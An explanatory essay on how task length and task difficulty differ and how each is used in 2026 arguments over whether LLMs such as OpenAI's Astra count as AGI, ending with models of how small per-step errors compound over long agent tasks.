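# Task Complexity and Task Difficulty in Debates over Whether LLMs Have Reached AGI

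## What makes a task complex and what makes it difficult

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. People disagree about whether large language models have reached it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reported that OpenAI thinks AGI may have arrived, or come close, with the Astra model it released in September 2026. Both sides cite the tasks these models can or cannot do. Some tasks impress people because they take many hours and hundreds of steps, and others because hardly anyone can do them, but a system can be good at one kind and poor at the other.

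### Models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next word in a passage of text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Predicting accurately takes more than grammar, since completing "the capital of Peru is" also requires a fact about Peru. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this makes next-word prediction a special training task, because a system that masters language also picks up a much wider range of abilities.

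On its own, a model only produces text. To run it as an agent, an engineer wraps it in software (a scaffold) that supplies a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes an action, the software performs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the task is finished or a set limit is reached. When asked to fix a faulty program, a chatbot replies with a suggestion, while an agent opens the file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Agents do most of the long tasks discussed in the AGI debate.

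A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) likens benchmarks to student exams. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, told the magazine that a model's success on the bar exam or the medical boards is little guarantee that it can do expert-level work in messy real conditions.

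### Long, hard, both or neither

Task complexity is how many steps a task takes and how those steps depend on one another. When only the number of steps or hours matters, "length" is the plainer word. Task difficulty is how much ability a task demands, and a task is probably difficult if few of those who try it succeed.

| | Easy: most who try succeed | Hard: few who try succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Adding two small numbers | Solving a chess problem with one surprising move |
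| **Long** | Addressing 1,000 envelopes | Designing a bridge |

A long task isn't complex unless many of its steps depend on one another. A mistake on one of the thousand envelopes doesn't affect the rest, so twenty friends could split the pile. Designing the bridge also takes many steps, but they can't be separated in the same way. The span affects the loads, the loads affect the piers, and bad soil under one pier can force the designer to reconsider the span. The chess problem is difficult even though it is very short. Its answer may be a single queen sacrifice that most players will miss, though anyone can check it once it is pointed out.

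A success rate also depends on who attempts the task. Science News noted in early 2025 that models could answer doctoral-level science questions yet miscount the r's in "strawberry". Newer models have improved, but the example shows that tasks can rank in a different order by human difficulty (measured on people) than by model difficulty (measured on AI models), so the two need separate names.

### Is complexity in the task or in the person?

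Psychologists long used "complexity" and "difficulty" loosely, and *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) lists papers from 1976 to 1985 that treat them as interchangeable. In organisational psychology, *Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) defined complexity by the task alone, without reference to the person doing it. Wood described every task as having products, acts needed to make them, and information cues that guide those acts. Component complexity rises with the number of distinct acts and cues, so addressing a thousand envelopes scores low because it repeats the same few acts. Coordinative complexity concerns how acts, cues and products relate, such as which act has to come first. Dynamic complexity comes from changes in those relations during the work.

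Two years later Campbell drew up a different list. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a task grows more complex with the number of possible routes to the outcome, the number of outcomes wanted, the conflict among those outcomes, and the uncertainty of the link between route and result. The list leaves out the number of acts, so a cake recipe with forty distinct steps, one route and one goal would count as fairly complex for Wood and simple for Campbell. Choosing a hospital site might get the opposite ratings, because the decision takes few acts but there are many candidate sites, and cheap land may be far from the patients. Campbell's complex tasks are closer to what AI researchers call messy tasks, which have unclear goals, missing context or no clear test of success.

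Neither list accounts for the person doing the work. Peter Robinson, an applied linguist, did so while looking for a way to order language lessons. He treats complexity as a property of the task and difficulty as dependent on the learner. *The Cognition Hypothesis, Task Design, and Adult Task-Based Language Learning* (Robinson, 2003) uses the example of giving directions from a map in a foreign language. In the simplest version, the speaker has time to plan, a route already marked, and a small map of a familiar area. Robinson removes these aids one at a time until the task resembles that of a passenger guiding a driver to a hotel through a city neither of them knows. Complexity in this sense helps explain why the same learner does worse on the fifth version than on the first, while difficulty helps explain why two learners perform differently on the same version, for example because one has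 a better working memory or less anxiety.

Robinson had already tested the map task in an experiment, reported in *Task complexity, task difficulty, and task production* (2001). On the complex version, speakers used a wider vocabulary but spoke less fluently, and their listeners stopped more often to check that they had understood. Learners also rated the complex version as more stressful. The order of the two versions made no significant difference to their ratings of difficulty.

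Robinson's terms don't fit AI well. His "complexity" includes reasoning demands, which he illustrates by comparing addition with calculus, but most people would say those tasks differ in difficulty. His "difficulty" is largely how demanding a task feels to the learner, which can't be used to score a benchmark. *Beyond Psychometrics* (Beckmann, Birney and Goode, 2017) describes difficulty in testing in terms of success rates, where a harder item is one that a smaller share of people answer correctly. Success rates can be measured for programs as well as people.

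Beckmann and colleagues warn that a success rate describes how difficult an item is but doesn't explain why. Saying that an item is hard because few people got it right is circular. An explanation requires analysing what the task demands before anyone attempts it, and they reserve the word "complexity" for the result of that analysis. The same caution applies to AI models. A 20% score on a benchmark leaves open whether the questions called for rare insight or whether the model failed to keep track of the steps in a long calculation.

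Counting a task's parts is not enough to measure its complexity, though. In *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, Beckmann and Goode (2017) used the results of 294 university students who had tried to steer four simulated systems by adjusting inputs to bring outputs to a target. The total numbers of variables and relationships were poor guides to how complex the steering was. A more promising guide was the largest number of influences on any single output, which is roughly how much a person had to consider at once. This is a good reason to keep dependence between steps in the definition of complexity, alongside the number of steps.

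Tasks with the same number of parts and links can still differ in difficulty. In experiments that Beckmann and colleagues describe, people explored a simulated system to find out which inputs drove which outputs. Some saw a cherry tree, with light, water and temperature affecting cherries, leaves and beetles, while others saw a machine with dials A, B and C and displays X, Y and Z. The underlying system and the instructions were identical, but the cherry-tree groups tended to learn less about the system and control it worse. They seem to have started with beliefs about cherry trees and not tested them systematically.

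Chen and colleagues go further and deny that complexity can be defined without reference to the person. A beginner in English reads "dog" as three letters, but a fluent reader reads it as one word. By their count, a novice solving 3x = 9 has to handle fifteen interacting symbols, while someone who knows algebra retrieves most of the procedure from memory as a unit. They found that only two of the 24 definitions of task complexity collected in an earlier review mention what the person already knows. They also distinguish complexity from difficulty in an unusual way. They consider learning the symbols of the periodic table difficult but not complex, because a student can learn each symbol without thinking about the others. By a success-rate test, the same task looks long and fairly easy, at least for a student with enough time.

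In *The Relationship Between Task Difficulty and Second Language Fluency in French*, Préfontaine and Kormos contrast Robinson with two linguists who disagree with him. Peter Skehan treats difficulty as a broader category that includes cognitive complexity. Lyle Bachman doubts that difficulty is a separate factor at all, and holds that it "resides in interactions" between the task, the person and the setting.

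The objection from prior knowledge is serious for AI because there is no neutral definition of a step; what counts as one depends on what the solver already knows. A model trained on thousands of sorting routines may write a new one in a single pass, where a student would need twenty separate decisions. The practical solution is to describe a task at one fixed level of detail, count the steps and dependencies at that level, and accept that the count depends on the description. Difficulty needs a different kind of label, one that specifies which person or model is attempting the task.

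### Why length and difficulty go together in people

In ordinary life, long jobs tend to be hard, partly because a job with more steps is more likely to include a hard one. If one step in a hundred is hard, and hard steps occur at random, a 10-step job has about a 10% chance of containing at least one hard step, while a 300-step job has about a 95% chance.

The rest of the association between length and difficulty comes from human limits. People get tired and bored. Their working memory, as Chen and colleagues stress, holds little new information and holds it briefly, so they forget earlier decisions during a long job. Employers know this and give long projects to experienced staff, which strengthens the association. The association also makes it tempting to use hours of skilled human labour as a measure of difficulty, and the "time horizon", which rates a model by the length of task it can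 complete, is easily read that way.

Some of these reasons don't apply to machines. Software does not get bored stuffing envelopes. An agent can save its decisions to a file and read them back word for word. Its operator can also run twenty copies of it at once, which helps a great deal with envelopes but much less with a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Computer scientists call the length of such a chain "depth" and the total number of operations "work". The arithmetic about hard steps still applies. Length also causes problems specific to LLMs, because they can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an early mistake stays in that text and can lead to later ones. Whether a long task is hard for a model therefore has to be measured.

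Machines can also replace a short, hard task with a long, easy one. Science News described how models with enough computing power can solve some visual puzzles by brute force, generating every possible answer and keeping the one that fits best. A chess program can likewise find the queen sacrifice without insight by trying every legal move. This approach works only when there are few enough possible answers to list and wrong ones are easy to spot.

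### Three definitions of AGI

How much these feats matter depends on the definition of AGI, which has changed. According to Science News, the term at first covered any task a human could do, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

The economic definition of AGI is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, complexity matters more than difficulty, because most jobs consist of ordinary steps that someone has to coordinate over weeks, and few employees work near the limit of human ability. An AI that ran an accounts department for a year would be strong evidence of AGI, while a single brilliant proof would be weak evidence because very little paid work resembles it.

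Other definitions use two scales, breadth and level of skill. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig relied on breadth alone when they announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Requiring a high level of skill as well brings in difficulty, since the natural way to show such skill is to succeed where most people fail. Task length hardly matters, because a system could qualify by doing well on thousands of varied questions that take ten minutes each.

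The remaining definition concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn and reason better. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released a benchmark for this kind of efficiency in 2019. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles gives a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, and the solver must work out the pattern and produce the next grid. The computer scientist Ben Recht criticised the test to Science News as "so specific and weird". Because the puzzles are short, they test difficulty, specifically how hard a task is for a solver that has never practised it. On this view, a finished project or a solved problem is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much data and practice went into it.

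## How long tasks and hard tasks are used in claims about AGI

People who claim that LLMs have or haven't reached AGI usually start from something a model did or failed to do, and define AGI afterwards, if at all. Four arguments of this kind recur, and each relies on a premise, often unstated, that treats a task's length as its difficulty or the reverse.

| Argument | What people observe | Premise that swaps length and difficulty | Conclusion |
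|---|---|---|---|
| Long-task | The model finishes tasks that take a skilled person a day | A task that takes a skilled person a day is hard | The model does hard things, so it is AGI |
| Hard-problem | The model solves problems that few experts can | Whoever solves such problems can also do ordinary work, however long | The model is general |
| Longer-puzzle | The model solves a short puzzle and fails a longer version | Failure on the longer version shows a lack of ability | The model cannot reason |
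| Easy-steps | Every step of a long job was easy | A job made of easy steps is itself easy | The job shows no intelligence |

The swapped premise is sometimes true, and it sounds plausible because longer tasks tend to be harder for people. Applying it to a model requires evidence that it holds there too.

### The long-task argument

The clearest example is *2026*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia published in January 2026. The firm defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and concludes that "long-horizon agents", which can keep working for a long time, "are functionally AGI". In its account, figuring things out takes knowledge, which models get from training, and reasoning, which they do by computing for longer before they answer. It also takes repeated attempts, which coding agents had recently begun to manage.

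Sequoia illustrates this with a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches LinkedIn and finds hundreds of job titles, but no way to tell who is good. It turns to recorded conference talks, keeps the speakers who drew an audience, checks their Twitter accounts, and looks for people who have lately gone quiet, since they may be tired of their jobs. Of the three people left, one has just changed jobs and another has just raised money for a company, so the agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after it started.

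A patient assistant could do any one of these steps. More impressively, the agent chooses each step based on the previous one, so the example is better evidence about complexity than about difficulty. The evidence is also weak, because Sequoia doesn't name the founder or report whether the candidate was good. The firm admits that agents still make things up, lose context and "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

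Sequoia argues that generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, fixing their mistakes and deciding what to do next, and that agents can now do the same. But generally intelligent people can also do things that don't require general intelligence, such as climbing stairs. The conclusion that agents are generally intelligent follows only if working this way for hours does require it.

The firm then extends a trend measured by METR, in which the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubled about every seven months. On that basis it expects agents to do a day of expert work reliably by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037. Because the forecast is stated in hours, it puts three different kinds of job in the same class, as a century's work. Cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials and reading every customer support ticket ever filed are enormous jobs, but they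 split into small pieces, like the thousand envelopes. Rewriting the whole US tax code so that it is coherent is harder to split up, because a change to one rule can upset many others.

The argument can be repaired in two ways. One is to show that the day-long tasks contain steps that few people can do, and that the model did those steps without help. The other is to drop the word "hard" and adopt the economic definition of AGI, under which long, ordinary work is the test. This second repair requires evidence that the model does most kinds of paid work reliably. Sequoia lists products by trade, such as Harvey's agents as law firm associates and XBOW's as security testers, but gives no success rates for them.

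### The hard-problem argument

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues made the most prominent scholarly case that today's LLMs already qualify as AGI, in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

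Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence the four academics use. The lowest level requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The academics hold that leading models meet the first two levels and that the third requires more than we expect of people.

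They require breadth across mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, as well as strong performance within each. This excludes the pocket calculator and means they don't infer generality from hard problems alone. But these requirements barely address the length of tasks. A conversation lasts minutes and an olympiad contestant works for a few hours at a time, while people's cognitive tasks also include editing a dictionary and running a clinical trial, which can take years.

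Chen, Belkin and colleagues would probably answer that such demands confuse intelligence with usefulness. As Erika Johnson reports, they complain that industry leaders set standards by profitability and ask for perfect reliability, which no person has. They also deny that intelligence needs autonomy, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, a reader replying on Daily Nous, wanted far more argument for this, since a general intelligence plausibly must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Another reader, Daniel Story, objected that the four define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the need for a body as human-centred bias. Similarly, if AGI means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, month-long tasks can't be excluded on the grounds that they demand reliability.

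The hard-problem argument works only if models find tasks hard in roughly the same order as people do, so that passing the hard ones implies passing the easier ones, and if skill on short problems carries over to long jobs. Results that OpenAI reported for its Astra model cast doubt on the argument. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a desktop computer. Very few people could attempt the mathematics, while office workers use desktop software all day. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the designers of each benchmark decide how demanding to make it, but the model scored higher on the tasks that people find harder, which is the reverse of what the argument needs.

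Another argument for generality relies on neither task length nor task difficulty. The writer Robin Sloan, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argues that the key word in AGI is "general". Earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold each had one purpose, whereas language models turned out to be useful for many. This argument is consistent, but it sets no minimum level of skill.

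### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He hedged on the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, given before the launch, saying that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He also hedged on the meaning of AGI, calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. Siegler (2026) concluded from this reply, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, that AGI had become a marketing term.

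The AGI Society also quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and cites the Stratechery interview, which doesn't contain the line. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) places a similar remark in the press briefing.

Brockman told Stratechery that the main advance was computer use, and at the briefing he stressed how fast Astra gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Most office workers can do these tasks, so the gain is in how much work gets done. He also cited a high score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence about difficulty because the solver must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. Speed at office tasks is relevant to the economic definition of AGI, and the ARC-AGI-3 score is relevant to the definition based on efficient learning. Neither is much evidence of whether Astra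 meets the other definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web notes that he gave no definition. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Those figures describe hardware, and his statement has no premise about long or hard tasks. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That financial interest doesn't make Huang wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence beyond his word.

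In March, Huang had offered a better test, which he didn't mention in his September post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Building one takes years of interdependent decisions, and nearly everyone who tries fails, so the test would cover both complexity and difficulty, though a single success might be luck. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the idea stays hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business.

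### How sceptics answered

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, quotes the reply but objects that Marcus, who had helped to write a definition of AGI, now relies on a list of ten tasks, and that several of these look more like superintelligence.

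Marcus drew up that list with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and they count success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg mentions three of them: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. A good screenplay is long and very hard to write, while almost anyone can laugh at the right moment. This mixture makes it difficult to pass on stamina or brilliance alone, which is an advantage over a single benchmark. Forrester has a point about the screenplay, however, because Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of a definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult, and hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre one.

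The economist Basil Halperin gave Roytburg an everyday example of a model's shortcomings. He had asked GPT-5.6, a model older than Astra, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The task is long but easy. His complaint matters a good deal under the economic definition, because work that needs constant supervision saves little labour. The example shows nothing about how the model would do on a hard problem, and only a little about Astra.

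Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected Astra to fail at some short, easy tasks. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't name one. A single confirmed case would refute the claim Walsh had in mind, that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. It would barely weaken a claim about paid work, unless the task came up often in people's jobs.

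Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, questioned OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

The AGI Society also found no generally accepted test. Its report, dated 10 September 2026, compares Astra's results with tests proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, the coffee test named after Steve Wozniak, and Nilsson's employment test, which a machine passes if it could do the jobs people are paid for. The evidence is incomplete because nobody has run Astra on some of the tests, and for the imitation game the society relies on results from earlier GPT models.

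The report is most useful for distinguishing what each system did. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society observes that abilities spread over several systems don't all belong to one of them, so if one model finds a proof and another formalises and verifies it, that doesn't show that either model can do both.

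In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, settles on the term "proto-AGI". He sees a major advance in agency, computer use and rapid learning, but no proof yet that Astra is better than people at most economically valuable work. He reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era, and concedes that such a claim is hard to falsify.

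### The longer-puzzle argument

Some arguments that LLMs can't reason rest on puzzles that researchers can lengthen without changing the rules. If a model solves the short version but fails the long one, a critic may say it never understood the method, because the long version needs no new idea.

Failure on a long task does not necessarily show a lack of understanding. A pupil who understands long multiplication can multiply two three-digit numbers on paper, which takes nine single-digit products and some adding. Two thirty-digit numbers need 900 products and far more carrying, though each step is as easy as before. Most pupils would make a mistake somewhere, but no teacher would conclude that they had never understood multiplication.

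A wrong answer on a long task shows a failure of reasoning only if nothing else could have caused it. Anyone who draws that conclusion therefore has to rule out occasional slips that add up and limits on how much text the model can write. The pattern of errors can help, because scattered slips suggest that the model has the method but applies it inconsistently, while the same wrong rule used throughout suggests that it lacks the method. If a person would need paper or a calculator for a task of that length, a model that fails without them hasn't fallen below the human standard.

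### The easy-steps argument

When an agent completes a long task, a sceptic can reply that it only did many simple things, such as the individual searches in Sequoia's recruiting story. This objection works only if the planning was also easy or someone other than the model did it, because choosing the steps and putting them in order can be hard even when each step is simple. If the founder had written out the sequence of searches, most of the credit would belong to the founder.

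Engineers often build part of the plan into the scaffold, and people disagree about whether that counts against the model. Bauschard points out that humans rely on notebooks, calculators and other people, so it isn't obvious why an AI system must give up its tools to qualify as AGI. This argument is reasonable for general-purpose tools but less convincing for a scaffold that an engineer wrote for the task being tested.

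In his reply on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argues that good output is never enough by itself to establish intelligence. In principle, he says, a large enough look-up table could store an answer to anything a person might type. Its answers might be perfect, but it would only find the matching entry, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table might have to be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers that irrelevant. He holds that we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to think they produce their answers in much the way we do.

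If Maudlin is right, no performance could prove intelligence, whether the task was long, hard or both. But his example doesn't show that a system that works by easy steps can't be intelligent. People are intelligent even though each of their nerve cells does something fairly simple. His argument depends on how the steps produce the answer, so dismissing an agent's long project as evidence of intelligence on these grounds requires evidence about the process inside the agent.

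The easy-steps argument is also hard to reconcile with the longer-puzzle argument. A critic who uses both counts a model's failures on long tasks against it but gives it no credit for succeeding on them. This is consistent only if staying accurate over many steps is necessary for intelligence but far from sufficient, and a critic who believes that should say what else is required.

### Building length into the definition

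In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed defining AGI on a scale of task length instead of by a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

| Time allowed to the experts | Some of the tasks at which the AI must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
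| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | Developing new apps, negotiating business deals |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, making new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

The time limit applies to the people but not to the AI. In 2023, Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

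He chose time because staying coherent over a long period is difficult even for humans, and because the longer an LLM runs, the less its situation resembles those in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and calendar time, so developers can gather less data from them. If these are the main obstacles, the length of task a system can handle is a sensible measure of progress.

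The definition also usefully separates length from difficulty. The time t sets the length, the requirement to beat most experts sets a level of difficulty, and "most cognitive tasks" adds breadth. The long-task argument lacks the difficulty and breadth requirements. By definition, a model is a one-day AGI if it beats most experts at most day-long tasks, but finishing some of them, however often, is not enough.

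A reader raised the main objection by comparing two jobs that would each take a person a month: summarising a 10,000-page book, and doing original research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The reader had done such research, and had spent a month or two developing a private set of concepts about how each part of the design affected the others. A book can be summarised in pieces, and the reader expected AI to manage that soon, but the lidar research seemed "forever beyond LLMs". Even if "forever" is too strong, two tasks of equal length can still make very different demands.

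Ngo accepted that AI wouldn't become capable of all month-long tasks at the same time, but he expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise guess. He also thought summarizing the book was harder than it looked, because an expert with a month to spend would produce a summary full of connected ideas, much better than a passable one.

Measuring a task by how long it takes also leaves out the time spent preparing for it. The same reader observed that the physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in a second because he has built up intuitions over years. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to pick only the questions a particular expert has studied. His reply defends the scale as an average over most tasks, but the example still shows that a one-second task can be extremely hard. Another reader noted that becoming a surgeon takes far more than a year. An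 AI that could do every existing job but learn no new ones would therefore leave people with work to do, even though it would rank high on the scale.

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always divide into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. This is doubtful for a proof, because finding the right way to divide it may be the hardest step, and a thousand competent mathematics students with a year each might never find it.

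Most of these objections weaken the forecast that accompanies the definition, but not the definition itself. A system that could summarise any book but never design a sensor would be a one-month AGI only if most month-long tasks resembled summarising a book. But if AI systems gained the two abilities many years apart, an employer could learn very little from a system's place on the scale about which month-long tasks to give it.

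## Theory: how small errors add up over many steps

A model can fail a long task even when every step is easy for it. Suppose the task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p (the step reliability). Suppose also that errors are independent, so a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. If a single mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times:

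success = pⁿ

| Step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability is hard to notice on a single step, but over 100 steps a model with 99% reliability usually fails, while one with 99.9% usually succeeds. The first has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of getting through 693.

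Errors multiply in this way only when the steps depend on one another, as in designing a bridge. Someone who addresses a thousand envelopes with 99% reliability still gets about 990 right.

By this formula, small errors could explain some of the failures cited in the longer-puzzle argument. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves a 10-step puzzle about nine times out of ten and a 1,000-step version almost never. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length and compared three shapes for the decline in success. The shape of pⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success dropped abruptly or fell past a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. A constant rate of small errors doesn't produce an abrupt drop, so those cases need another explanation, such as a limit on how much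 the model can keep track of.

### One hard step among many easy ones

Suppose a task has 999 steps that a model completes with 99.99% reliability each and one step that it completes only 5% of the time. The model gets through all the easy steps about 90% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.90 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. The hard step accounts for nearly all of the failure, since making it certain would raise the overall chance to about 90%, while making the easy steps perfect would raise it only to 5%.

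A chain of 1,000 steps, each with a 99.69% chance of success, also succeeds about 4.5% of the time, even though no step is hard. The overall success rate therefore can't show whether a model failed because the task was long or because part of it was difficult. Telling these causes apart requires looking at where the attempts went wrong.

Regular success is more informative, because a chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. A model that completes a 1,000-step task half the time must get every step right at least half the time, and its typical step reliability must be about 99.93%, so almost every step was easy for it. This weakens the long-task argument that finishing a day of work proves the model did something hard. Some steps may still be hard for people, but the job's length isn't evidence of that.

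### What repetition buys

An engineer can make a long chain more reliable without improving the model by running three copies on each step and taking the majority answer. The vote is right if all three copies are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.99, this is about 0.9997. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 74% of the time instead of 0.004%, for three times the computation. With five copies, it succeeds about 99% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting on subtasks to solve a puzzle of more than a million steps.

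These gains depend on the copies making independent errors, and copies of one model may well make the same ones. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from a misreading that every copy shares. Voting can't remove those errors, so step reliability stays near 99.5% and a 1,000-step task succeeds less than 1% of the time.

Voting also requires someone to know the steps in advance, so that every copy answers the same question. This is easy for a puzzle with fixed rules. In open-ended work, one copy may decide to interview customers while another starts on a prototype, so their answers can't be put to a vote.

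Voting also lowers accuracy when the model usually gets a step wrong and the wrong copies agree. A majority vote among three copies turns a 5% chance of being right into 0.7%. In the task with one hard step, voting on every step would make the easy steps almost perfect but cut overall success from 4.5% to 0.7%. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but the engineer can't count on that.

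A reliable check on the answer is much more useful for a hard step, because then one correct attempt is enough. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, sixty independent attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts often give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks and found that a system's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the system and the length of the task, the figure would be about 60%. Repeating a whole task would therefore produce a success less often than the calculation for independent attempts suggests, though errors on single steps may be less correlated.

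### Ord's half-life model

The formula pⁿ requires a count of steps, which depends on how finely someone divides the task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoided this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring tasks in minutes of human work. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The predicted success rate for an hour-long task is then the same whether it consists of six 10-minute steps or one 20-minute step and forty 1-minute ones.

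A constant failure rate is also what makes radioactive atoms decay with a half-life. An agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates this from agents' results on tasks of known human length. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat that to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

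The formula also predicts the 80% horizon, the length of task that the agent completes four times out of five. Setting success to 0.8 gives t/h = log 0.8 / log 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the measurements were.

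### Testing the half-life on GPT-5

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes. From that, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR measured about 25 minutes. For 25-minute tasks, the formula predicts 88% success, compared with METR's 80%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in other models. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

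As an explanation, Ord had already suggested in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. For example, GPT-5 might have a half-life of 35 minutes on half of all tasks and 22 hours on the other half. These values are invented to match the two measured horizons.

| Task length | Harder half of tasks | Easier half of tasks | All tasks together | Ord's formula, one half-life of 137 minutes |
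|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 61% | 99% | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 7% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 78% | 39% | 9% |

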